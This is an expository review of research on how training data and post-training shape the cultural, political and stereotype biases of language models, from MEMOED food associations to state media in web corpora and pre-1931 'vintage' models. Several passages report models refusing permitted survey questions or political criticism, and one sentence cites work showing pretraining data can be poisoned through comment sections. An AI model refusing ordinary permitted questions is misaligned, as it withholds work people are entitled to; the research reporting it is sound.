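A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If a recipe page mentions Japan 8 times and other cultures twice, the log ratio is log₂(8/2), or 2. It is −2 if the page mentions Japan twice and other cultures 8 times, and 0 if the counts are equal.

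A document with a ratio of 0 or more counts as evidence if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B could process at once. If the ratio is between −1 and 0, meaning that other cultures get up to twice as many mentions, the culture and the item must appear within two sentences of each other. A travel guide to the whole of Asia therefore rarely counts as evidence about Japanese food, even if it describes miso soup well.

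The next step adjusts for how common the item is:

contribution score = documents that count as evidence / all documents that mention the item

MEMOED calculates this score for each culture the model named the item for, then converts the scores to z-scores. A culture with a z-score of at least 2.6 has a "memorised association" with the item. Suppose the model named a dish for 20 cultures, with a contribution score of 60% for Vietnam and 1% for each of the others. Vietnam's z-score is √19, or about 4.4, so the dish counts as memorised for Vietnam. Roast turkey has no such outlier. If the model named an item for five cultures or fewer, MEMOED instead selects the culture with the highest score, as long as that score is above 1/110.

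"Memorised" here means that a distinctive link in the corpus also appears in the model's answers, a looser meaning than in research on copied passages. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without the relevant documents, so they did not test whether those documents caused the answers.

### Four kinds of association

By this test, memorised associations accounted for 46% of the 2,370 different foods and 26% of the 1,002 different garments that the model named. These percentages count each item once, however often the model named it, even though most of its answers repeated a few generic items.

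| Kind of association | Example | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse association | Chicken or jeans, for almost anyone | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Cross-culture generalisation | A kimono for a South Korean | 11% | 4% |
| Weak association generalisation | A "robe" for a Japanese person, in place of a kimono | about 5% | about 3% |
| Memorised association | Miso soup for a Japanese person | 4.1% | 0.8% |

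A diffuse association is an item that the model named for at least half of the cultures. In cross-culture generalisation, the model names an item for one culture but has memorised its association with another. A weak association generalisation is a vaguer relative of an item the model has learned. Li and colleagues identified these by having the assistant version of OLMo define the memorised items, then matching the wording of the definitions to the remaining items.

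A description of a Ghanaian neighbour as eating chicken and wearing a shirt can be accurate, but it would fit a Norwegian equally well. Word frequency explains much of this pattern. Almost all the diffuse garments occurred at least 1,000 times as often in the corpus as the memorised ones, so the model is generally much more likely to sample "shirt" than "yukata".

Individual cultures varied widely around the averages. Memorised foods made up 42.2% of the answers for Mexico and none of those for Trinidad. For 65 of the 110 cultures, the model had no memorised garment at all. For cultures that the corpus rarely mentions, most of the other answers were generic items, and some were items from other countries. The more documents the corpus had about a culture's food, the more often that culture's dishes appeared in answers about other cultures (correlation 0.72). The model tended to give more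 foreign dishes for cultures with fewer such documents. For Chileans, for example, it gave churrasco, which MEMOED assigns to Brazil.

The number of memorised foods also rose with the number of documents that mention the culture (correlation 0.67). Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model saw too little about rare cultures to learn their customs. That is plausible, but the method itself produces some of the correlation, because MEMOED uses document counts from the same corpus to classify foods as memorised.

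MEMOED also handles shared customs badly, because it tests whether a culture stands out from the rest. Suppose two countries have equally strong links with a dish and the other cultures have none. If the model named the dish for n cultures, each of the two has a z-score of √((n − 2)/2), so neither reaches the threshold of 2.6 unless n is at least about 16. No z-score can exceed √(n − 1), so an item named for only six or seven cultures can never pass. The study counts biryani as memorised for India but as a cross-culture generalisation for Pakistan, where it is a national favourite. So some of the 11% of food answers in that row of the table are good ones.

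As a check on MEMOED, 257 people born in eight of the countries judged whether items came from their culture or were emblematic of it. Their judgments agreed fairly well with MEMOED's, scoring 0.85 for clothing and 0.67 for food, where 1 is perfect agreement. In some of the disagreements, MEMOED had found a real association. It linked business suits with Japan and Western-style bridal gowns with India. People in those countries do wear them, though few would choose them as national symbols.

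The proportions apply to one small model prompted in English. A larger model can store more of these links, so it may give fewer generic answers.

### When a common word is harder to recognise

MEMOED's results suggest that a model's knowledge of a culture's customs would improve if they appeared more often in its corpus, but evidence from Arabic complicates this. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) collected 58,086 names, places, foods and other items associated with Arab or Western culture, each in both Arabic and English. They placed the items in passages based on social media posts and had models pick them out.

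When given the passages in Arabic, Llama 3.3 70B identified 81% of the Arab places and 96% of the Western ones. With English translations of the same passages, it identified 98.6% and 99.9%. Because the gap nearly disappears in translation, a lack of information about the Arab world cannot explain it. Part of the improvement may come from capital letters, which mark place names in English and don't exist in Arabic. The gap also varied with the type of item. In Arabic, the model did almost equally well on Arab and Western foods, and slightly better on Arab drinks than on Western ones.

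The companies behind these models have not published their training data, so Naous and Xu used mC4, a large collection of web text, to estimate how common each item was. Models did best on items that occurred between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. They did worse on very rare items, as expected, but also on Arab items that occurred more than a million times.

Many of those very common items are also ordinary words. "Makloube" is a dish of rice and meat, but the word also means "flipped" in Arabic, whereas "lasagna" in Arabic letters means only the food. Most of the million appearances of "makloube" in the corpus taught the model the meaning "flipped". The largest models' accuracy barely reached 70% for Arab place names with a second meaning, compared with nearly 90% for those without one.

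Languages that share a script cause a similar problem. Persian, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish are also written in Arabic letters, and the name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane matches a Persian word for weight. Models did worse on Arab places and foods whose names were also common strings in these languages.

The way software divides text into tokens adds to the difficulty. Common words usually get their own token, so a place name that is also a common adjective becomes a single token with two unrelated uses, which the model can tell apart only from the surrounding words. Models were least accurate on these one-token names and did better on names split into several tokens. Models with very large Arabic vocabularies, which turn more words into single tokens, did worse than models with medium-sized ones. These models also differ in other ways, so vocabulary size may not be the whole cause. The problem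 was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, so it cannot come only from English dominating the corpus.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extends the comparison to nine Asian languages. Native speakers collected sentences with a gap that calls for a local item, such as a Korean post about what the writer must try on a trip to Korea. The team then compared the probabilities that four models gave to local and Western items in the gap. The share of comparisons in which the Western item had the higher probability was usually 30–40%. This share was only slightly higher for sentences that would suit an item from anywhere, so cues such as the mention of Korea had little effect.

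Naous and colleagues expected a good model to score close to 0–5%, but they had no human baseline. Coffee might be a more probable word than an obscure Korean drink even in a post about Korea. The comparison between models is easier to interpret. Where a model comes from seems to matter for customs, since Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. This is probably because its corpus contained more text in those languages, though Alibaba has not published the details.

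### Placing a model on a map of values

Researchers can mark a model right or wrong on what goes into the dish makloube. Questions about values, such as whether abortion is justifiable, have no right answer, so researchers compare the model's answers with those people have given in surveys.

The best-known comparison uses a chart by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, which plots each country's answers as a point on two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the importance of religion. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress equality, tolerance and taking part in public decisions. On the usual chart, Sweden is near the top right, secular and self-expressive, while Egypt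 is near the bottom left.

The positions come from ten survey measures:

- how happy people are, and whether they trust others;
- whether they want more respect for authority, and whether they would sign a petition;
- how important God is to them, and how proud they are of their country;
- whether homosexuality and abortion are justifiable;
- two combined scores, one for political priorities and one for the qualities that people want children to learn.

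A statistical method called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most between countries, PC₁, and the one that captures most of the remaining variation, PC₂. Researchers rescale these sums to get the coordinates:

horizontal position = 1.81 × PC₁ + 0.38

vertical position = 1.61 × PC₂ − 0.01

Researchers place a model on the map by giving it the same ten questions and applying the same weights to its answers. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. All five gave answers that resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

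Tao and colleagues then told the models to answer as a person from a particular country would. For the three newest models, this brought the answers closer to the survey results for 71–81% of countries and territories. These models had evidently learned something about how opinions differ around the world that their default answers did not reflect. The method did not help for the other 19–29% of countries and territories, and it does little for users who don't think to name a country.

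### How much of a model's position is noise

A person who says that God is very important in their life will probably give the same answer the next day, even to a less polite interviewer. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested whether models are also this consistent. They put the ten questions to 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four Chinese models and AceGPT, which was trained for Arabic speakers. They asked each question with 30 different introductions, in neutral, friendly and combative tones, and repeated one version ten times to measure random variation.

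For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between introductions) / variation between models

All three quantities are standard deviations. If a model's answers to a ten-point question vary by 0.4 between repeats and by 1.0 between introductions, and the 12 models' average answers vary by 1.2, the ratio is (0.4 + 1.0)/1.2, or about 1.17. A value above 1 means the model's own inconsistency is larger than the typical difference between models.

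The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 measurable cases, and above 2 in 14. It was above 1 on six of the ten questions for GPT-4o but on only two for the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the larger model wasn't more consistent. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer after 25 of 29 changes to the introduction, though the difference was usually small.

Changing only the tone of the introduction moved the European model Mistral 7B by 2.41 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries. Qwen2.5 3B moved by at most 0.11. Two researchers following reasonable procedures could therefore place Mistral beside different sets of countries because one chose a friendly introduction and the other a neutral one.

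The count of 49 overstates the problem in one way. The formula adds the two kinds of noise, but independent sources of error usually combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example above, that would give √(0.4² + 1.0²)/1.2, or about 0.90, which is below the threshold. The count understates the problem in another way, because the team could not fully measure random variation in the commercial models and recorded none for Claude.

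The ratio's denominator measures differences between models, not between countries. If every model gave nearly the same Swedish-sounding answer, the "signal" would be tiny and the ratio could be high, even though the shared tendency was real. The 49 cases are good evidence against ranking models by their cultural position, but not against the general finding of Tao and colleagues, which held up. With a neutral introduction, all ten models the team could place were in the self-expression half of the map, and their average position was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had reported for GPT models.

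The team could not place the other two models because Llama 3.1 8B always refused to answer on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT always refused to answer on national pride. Refusals like these probably come from post-training, and they remove the questions that divide countries most. Leaving those questions out would make a model that refuses them look more moderate than it is, and rewording a question to avoid a refusal can change the result. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced "How important is God" with a phrase about the role of God, that question became the least reliable of the ten.

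Nguyen and Ahmad also describe an earlier paper, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), which tested five leading models and found three weaknesses in evaluations of this kind. The models' answers were unstable, their positions on some cultural questions did not predict their positions on others, and prompts could not reliably steer them toward a given culture. Even perfectly stable answers would show only that a model responds in a consistent pattern, not that it has values in the sense that a person does.

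### Why a model's origin says little about its values

Tao and colleagues attributed the models' position to the composition of their training data. Common Crawl contains far more English than any other language. On the simplest version of this explanation, a model built for Arabic or Chinese speakers should give answers closer to theirs. The results so far mostly don't fit that prediction.

AceGPT is a version of Llama 2 that was trained further on Arabic text. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared its answers to questions in English and Arabic with those of survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. The figures below are similarity scores out of 100. The soft score gives partial credit for answers that are close on the scale, and the hard score counts only exact matches.

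| Model | Egypt, soft score | United States, soft score | Egypt, hard score | United States, hard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 46.3 | 63.1 | 24.5 | 36.7 |
| AceGPT Chat | 47.8 | 52.8 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.6 | 64.9 | 26.0 | 39.3 |

The paper concludes that every model it tested was closer to Americans than to Egyptians. This holds for the soft score, but on exact matches AceGPT was slightly closer to Egyptians. AceGPT's answers were much further from the American answers than Llama 2 Chat's were, but only a little closer to the Egyptian ones. Training on Arabic text evidently changed the answers without simply replacing American opinions with Egyptian ones.

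Nguyen and Ahmad had a similar result. When they filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, as an illustration, the model's nearest neighbours on the map were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. Their three Qwen models, from China, were all in the self-expression half. The two smaller ones were also by far the most secular of the ten models, and China and Japan do lie in that direction on the axis. The largest, at seven billion parameters, was on the traditional side.

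A study with a different method also found no advantage for the home country. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, had an American, a Polish and a Chinese model answer survey questions as 63 kinds of people, defined by country, sex, age and education. They compared each set of answers with the real distribution using Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the answers would have to move along the scale to match. "Agree" therefore counts as closer to "strongly agree" than "strongly disagree" does.

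None of the three models matched its own country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3 4B, had its worst result with Chinese respondents, scoring 0.436 on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the greatest possible distance). It was also by far the smallest of the three, which may have made it worse at playing any role.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned each model on the five groups it had matched worst. For the Polish model, this reduced the overall mismatch by 16.8%, and its match with all five groups improved. But the groups it matched worst changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people, which a developer who checked only the five targeted groups would have missed.

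Some evidence suggests that a model's origin matters. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives in their output. But two chatbots are too few to separate the effect of nationality from their other differences. Models from the same company can differ too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were about three units apart on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, farther than tone moved any model.

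These results weaken the claim that a corpus's mix of cultures determines a model's values, but they don't refute it. A Chinese developer may train on much English text, and AceGPT started from the weights of a mostly English model. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked their questions only in English, which could favour opinions usually expressed in English. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a study of 64 countries in which asking the questions in a country's own language brought the answers somewhat closer to that country's, though Western countries kept their advantage.

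Post-training is another likely influence. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite research by David Rozado, who found left-leaning political preferences in most chatbots but comparatively neutral answers from base models. *Faithful or evasive?*, a paper on translation, describes an evaluation in which Chinese and American models grouped more by how their developers had aligned them than by nationality. If developers in both countries reward similar answers, or train on each other's chatbot conversations, their models' opinions may converge whatever the pretraining data contained.

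Researchers also don't know what extra training data reliably improves a model's cultural awareness. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on each of 9–13 datasets in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese. They tested knowledge, values and norms separately and looked for dataset features, such as varied vocabulary, that were associated with better results. The most useful feature varied by language, model and test.

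A model's origin thus seems to affect its handling of customs and values differently. Qwen was the best of four models at choosing Chinese foods and names for a sentence, yet related models did not answer surveys as Chinese people do. One plausible reason is that text contains more concrete evidence of customs than of values. Many recipes mention soy sauce, but few documents record how an ordinary person in Henan would rate the importance of God from one to ten. People who write about such questions online are also unlikely to be typical of their country.

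### When bias appears in training

Researchers can identify which stage of training produced a model's bias by comparing versions saved during training, but not by examining the finished model alone. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 saved versions of language models in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They measured social stereotypes about gender, race, profession and similar categories rather than national values, so their results bear only indirectly on the map.

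Their tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one description, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall preference.

In OLMo 2 1B, the score rose most steeply during the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining, while the model was also acquiring basic language skills. It changed little after that. The timing suggests that the model learns stereotypes the way it learns grammar and common phrases, from words that often occur together.

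To check this, the team measured how strongly the words in each pair are associated in the corpus, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

If two words occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their PMI is log₂(4), or 2. For each pair of sentences, the team compared the PMI of the stereotyped wording with that of the alternative. Before training, this difference was unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onward, the model consistently tended to favor stereotypes more strongly when they had stronger support in the corpus. This is a correlation, but it appears so early in training that the corpus is a likely source of the preferences.

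The choice of training data had smaller and less predictable effects than one might expect. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models with one billion parameters, each trained on a different data recipe. Removing Reddit from one corpus brought the gender scores on both tests closer to 50% but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Keeping only the documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the score on one test by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

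Mixing two corpora produced no steady trend either:

| Share of the DCLM corpus (the rest is Dolma) | Bias score on StereoSet |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97% |
| 25% | 61.82% |
| 50% | 61.40% |
| 75% | 63.49% |
| 100% | 61.92% |

Most of these differences are too small to interpret. The team also studied ten models that differed only in their random starting point, and their scores on this test had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. Those models were smaller, so the comparison is rough, but chance alone could produce most of the variation in the table. Chance matters even more for narrower categories. On the other test, scores for stereotypes about physical appearance differed by more than 19 points among the ten models.

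Post-training changed the scores little. To see whether it had altered the underlying mechanism, the team added noise to the model's representation of the group in the sentence, such as "Italy", which weakened the stereotype. They then restored the original signal at one point inside the model and measured how much of the preference returned:

share recovered = (restored preference − disrupted preference) / (original preference − disrupted preference)

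If the preference starts at 0.10, falls to 0.02 after the disruption and rises to 0.06 after the repair, the repair has restored half of what was lost. In three model families, signals from the base model worked about as well in the post-trained model as that model's own signals, and vice versa. Post-training apparently left the stored association in place.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pretraining. The evidence that models learn bias early is strong, but the case against relying on post-training to correct it is weaker. The tests measure how probable a model finds ready-made sentences, whereas most people see only the answers it writes. An assistant could learn to avoid insulting Italians in conversation while still giving the word "lazy" a high probability in a test sentence about them. The largest model in the study also had only 13 billion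 parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading systems.

A smaller experiment from Indonesia suggests that the source of the text may matter when the sources differ more sharply. In *IndoBias*, Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 pairs of sentences about local stereotypes, such as whether Sundanese people are friendly or cold. They trained the same small model from scratch on different Indonesian texts. The model trained on web pages favoured the stereotype in 58.5% of pairs, compared with 55.5% for Wikipedia and 54.6% for news articles. The researchers suspect that unreviewed web text contains more prejudice. However, the gap between web pages and Wikipedia is about 16 pairs, and they trained the model only once on each mixture.

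Adding Javanese and Sundanese text usually raised the bias scores. Models that other developers had already adapted to the region's languages also favoured local stereotypes more than the models they were built from. Sailor2 8B, for instance, scored about six points higher on average than the version of Qwen2.5 it was based on. Some of the increase may reflect better language ability, because a model that can barely process Sundanese can hardly favour one Sundanese stereotype over another. But text about a region's customs, such as cooking and marriage, is also likely to contain people's views of their neighbours.

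## What happens when the training text is changed

Most research on bias compares a finished model with the corpus it learned from. A resemblance between the two is weak evidence that the corpus caused the model's answers. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, made one of the most careful comparisons of this kind. They sampled documents from the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three model families whose corpora do not overlap. Software then labelled each document's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. For each issue, they calculated:

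corpus stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

If 300 documents support more welfare spending and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. The team also had the models respond to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, collected 2,160 answers to each, and scored the models' stances on the same scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88.

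Each of these correlations rests on only eight data points, one per issue. A bigger problem is that the stances of the four pretraining corpora also correlated with one another, at 0.96 on average, so a model would resemble a corpus it had never seen almost as closely as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their result is an association and does not establish that changing the data would shift the answers proportionally.

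To measure causal influence, a researcher has to change the text, keep everything else the same and compare the two models:

effect of a text = answers of the model trained with it − answers of the model trained without it

Retraining a large model is so expensive that every experiment that changes the training text involves a compromise. Some teams train a finished model a little further on the text they want to study. Others pretrain small models or replace the whole corpus.

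### Chinese state media

Governments that control the press also influence what text web crawlers can collect. They publish large amounts of free text and remove criticism, while many independent newspapers charge readers or block crawlers. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this affects models made by companies those governments don't regulate. They combined six studies, five of them about China.

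The first study searched CulturaX for text from what the researchers call "state-coordinated media". They used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to Chinese government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. A web page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles that human readers would generally suspect copying.

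About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The rate was higher among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword, while pages about football and the weather were close to the overall rate. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. A developer who removed those sites from a corpus would miss most of the matching text, because other websites had copied it.

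Companies may filter such text out before training, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised it. The researchers chose the 1,000 phrases of 20 words that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words and checked whether it produced something close to the remaining ten. Three Claude and GPT models from 2024 and two older GPT models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the rest of CulturaX.

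This is a weaker test than a matched comparison, because the endings were short, loose matches could count, and the ordinary phrases were probably in the training data too. The team estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so guessing is a less likely explanation. But a model could have learned an official slogan from a foreign newspaper that quoted it.

The third study is the only one that changed a model's training text. The team took Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese, and trained separate copies on three kinds of Chinese document:

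- news articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from state-controlled media, with similar topics, dates and lengths;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, with matches to state-coordinated media removed.

Every copy then received the same post-training on English instructions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama model that had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the copy's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from a copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time.

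All three kinds of document made the answers more favourable, so the 80% is not entirely due to government scripts. The important result is that scripted articles had a stronger effect than state-controlled articles about similar events. After 64,000 documents, the models' answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" differed as follows:

| Additional Chinese text | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
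| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| Ordinary web pages | Yes, an autocratic state led by the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country with a "people's democracy" |

The effect was largest when the questions were in Chinese. It carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, whose writing shares some tokens with Chinese. The scripted articles also affected answers in English.

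The experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles would have in ordinary pretraining. The model was trained on them last, and recent text usually influences the weights more than text from early in training. The articles also made up a large part of all the Chinese text in its training. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1, but they stress that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles the way companies train models. The 80% is the share of wins, so a slightly more favorable answer counts as much as a complete reversal.

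### From one model to commercial products

Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT or Claude, so the other three studies test for the pattern expected from the Llama experiment. If state media in the training text makes answers more favourable to the Chinese government, and the effect is strongest in the language of that text, a commercial model should answer more favourably in Chinese than in English.

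In the fourth study, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8%, no different from guessing. When a language model was the judge, it rated the Chinese-language answer more favourable 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States.

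The fifth study replaced the researchers' questions with ones that people had really asked, 822 from logs of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The result was the same. Such answers may spread through what people write with ChatGPT. Half of the political requests in a sample from the logs asked it to write something, such as a school essay, while only 30% asked for information or an opinion.

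These comparisons have an obvious alternative explanation. Even without state scripts, people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, and a model trained on both would reflect the difference.

The sixth study partly addresses this by looking beyond China. It covers 37 countries, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language. The team asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in that language and in English, using about 134 questions per country, and compared the results with a ranking of press freedom. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in the local language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local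 one.

Norwegian did not show the same effect as Vietnamese, which is evidence against the explanation that people always write more kindly about their own country. The pattern also held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English, and it did not appear in questions about the United States and China, which they included as a check. But countries with little press freedom also differ from freer ones in wealth, in how much text they put online and in what people dare to write. Fear of punishment could lead people to write favourably without a government script, although that would still be an effect of state control.

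Waight and colleagues accept that each of the six studies has other, possibly more harmless explanations, but argue that influence through training data best fits all six. Their argument seems right for China, where they have text in a corpus, an experiment and the predicted difference between languages. For the 37 other countries, they have only the difference between languages. They found no evidence that any government had set out to influence the models.

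The commercial models in the paper were obsolete by the time it appeared, because peer review had taken almost a year and a half, so Waight and colleagues published newer results on a companion website. Their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, reports that the findings held when they tested the latest ChatGPT and Claude models and added DeepSeek and Grok. They also repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-5.5, this time covering 38 countries, and found the same strong pattern. The effect is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of older models. The new results don't add causal evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI can remove state media from GPT-5.5's training data and retrain it.

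A model's developer can affect its answers more than the language of the question does. When researchers compared DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1's answer was more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese.

A government's rules can also affect what a model refuses to write. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The board asked ten models for political criticism of leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of those about freer countries, even though the tests took place in Australia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused many of these requests, often citing laws against insulting a monarch, while Gemini 3 Flash refused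 none. Models from the same company are likely to have learned from similar text, so this difference probably comes from post-training.

### State media in 114 languages

The Chinese case raises the question of how much state media there is in corpora generally. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) helps to answer it with a dataset released in October. The team searched FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. The dataset distinguishes outlets with independent editors, such as the BBC, from government-controlled ones, such as Russia's RT.

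In the English crawls, controlled outlets provided 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last part of the rise to the many independent publishers that blocked web crawlers around 2024. As a share of all English pages, controlled outlets rose less, from about 0.14% to about 0.18%, because state media of both kinds together fell from 0.36% to 0.19%. These figures apply the 2025 classification of outlets to every year. With the 2022 classification, controlled outlets rose from 33% to 82% of state media pages.

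State media makes up much more of the text in smaller languages. It provides 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, mostly from state-controlled outlets. It also provides 7.7% of the pages in one of the two written forms of Norwegian, but all of those come from independent broadcasters.

For Chinese, the figure is only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied wording wherever it appeared. Only 12% of the matches in CulturaX came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%. The corpora differ, so the agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that the dataset greatly understates how far state media spreads.

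The dataset measures what is in the corpora but does not test how it affects training. Li and colleagues found, though, that a model which looks up a country's state media before answering a question about disputed territory leans towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest with English articles, which governments write for foreigners. Someone without a national press could also try to plant text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that getting harmful text into web corpora through public comment sections is feasible.

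### Models without later history

A much larger change is to replace the whole corpus with old books and newspapers. A modern model can imitate the style of 1913, but its weights still encode knowledge of the two world wars. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare this to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement who cannot forget what came after it. They argue that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. A vintage language model avoids the problem if its training text really stops at the chosen date.

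The largest such model described so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) also describes a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained on present-day web pages with the same amount of computing. Talkie is therefore one of the few large models of its kind that can be compared directly with a modern counterpart.

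The twin models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The rest of the gap may have little to do with the period. Software had transcribed talkie's books from scans and made many errors. In a separate experiment, models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on transcriptions by people, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. The old corpus also covers different subjects, so the twins' training texts differ in at least period, transcription quality and subject matter.

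To see whether talkie's knowledge stopped where it should, Levine and colleagues measured how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The measure is:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

A description of 100 bytes with a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2 bits per byte. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. With a few examples in the prompt, talkie could write simple programs in Python, a language invented sixty years after its training text ends. In one case, the prompt included a function that shifts letters forward in the alphabet, and talkie wrote the function that shifts them back by changing a plus sign to a minus. All its successes were about this simple, and the modern twin did far better.

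The training text of a second English model, TypewriterLM, stops at 1913. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens, almost 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. On a test of everyday common sense, TypewriterLM scored 36.2% and a modern model, Qwen3 4B, scored 66.2%. When the team rewrote the questions in the prose of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%. Some of a vintage model's apparent lack of ability is therefore unfamiliarity with modern English.

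### How the present gets in

Keeping later text out of a corpus is difficult. Old books carry modern introductions and footnotes, and catalogues contain wrong dates. Despite Levine and colleagues' filter, talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from the New Deal. It had also learned something about the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM had learned of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced this to library records that list a journal under the year it began, which let in volumes published decades later.

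Researchers tested several vintage models on 1,744 events from before and after each model's cut-off. An answer passed the lenient test if it gave correct information that wasn't in the question, and the strict test if it also gave the right year. GPT-1900 is a smaller model trained on text from before 1900.

| Model | Cut-off | Earlier events, strict | Earlier events, lenient | Later events, lenient |
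|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base model | 1930 | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| talkie, assistant | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| GPT-1900, assistant | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 1913 | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, assistant | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |

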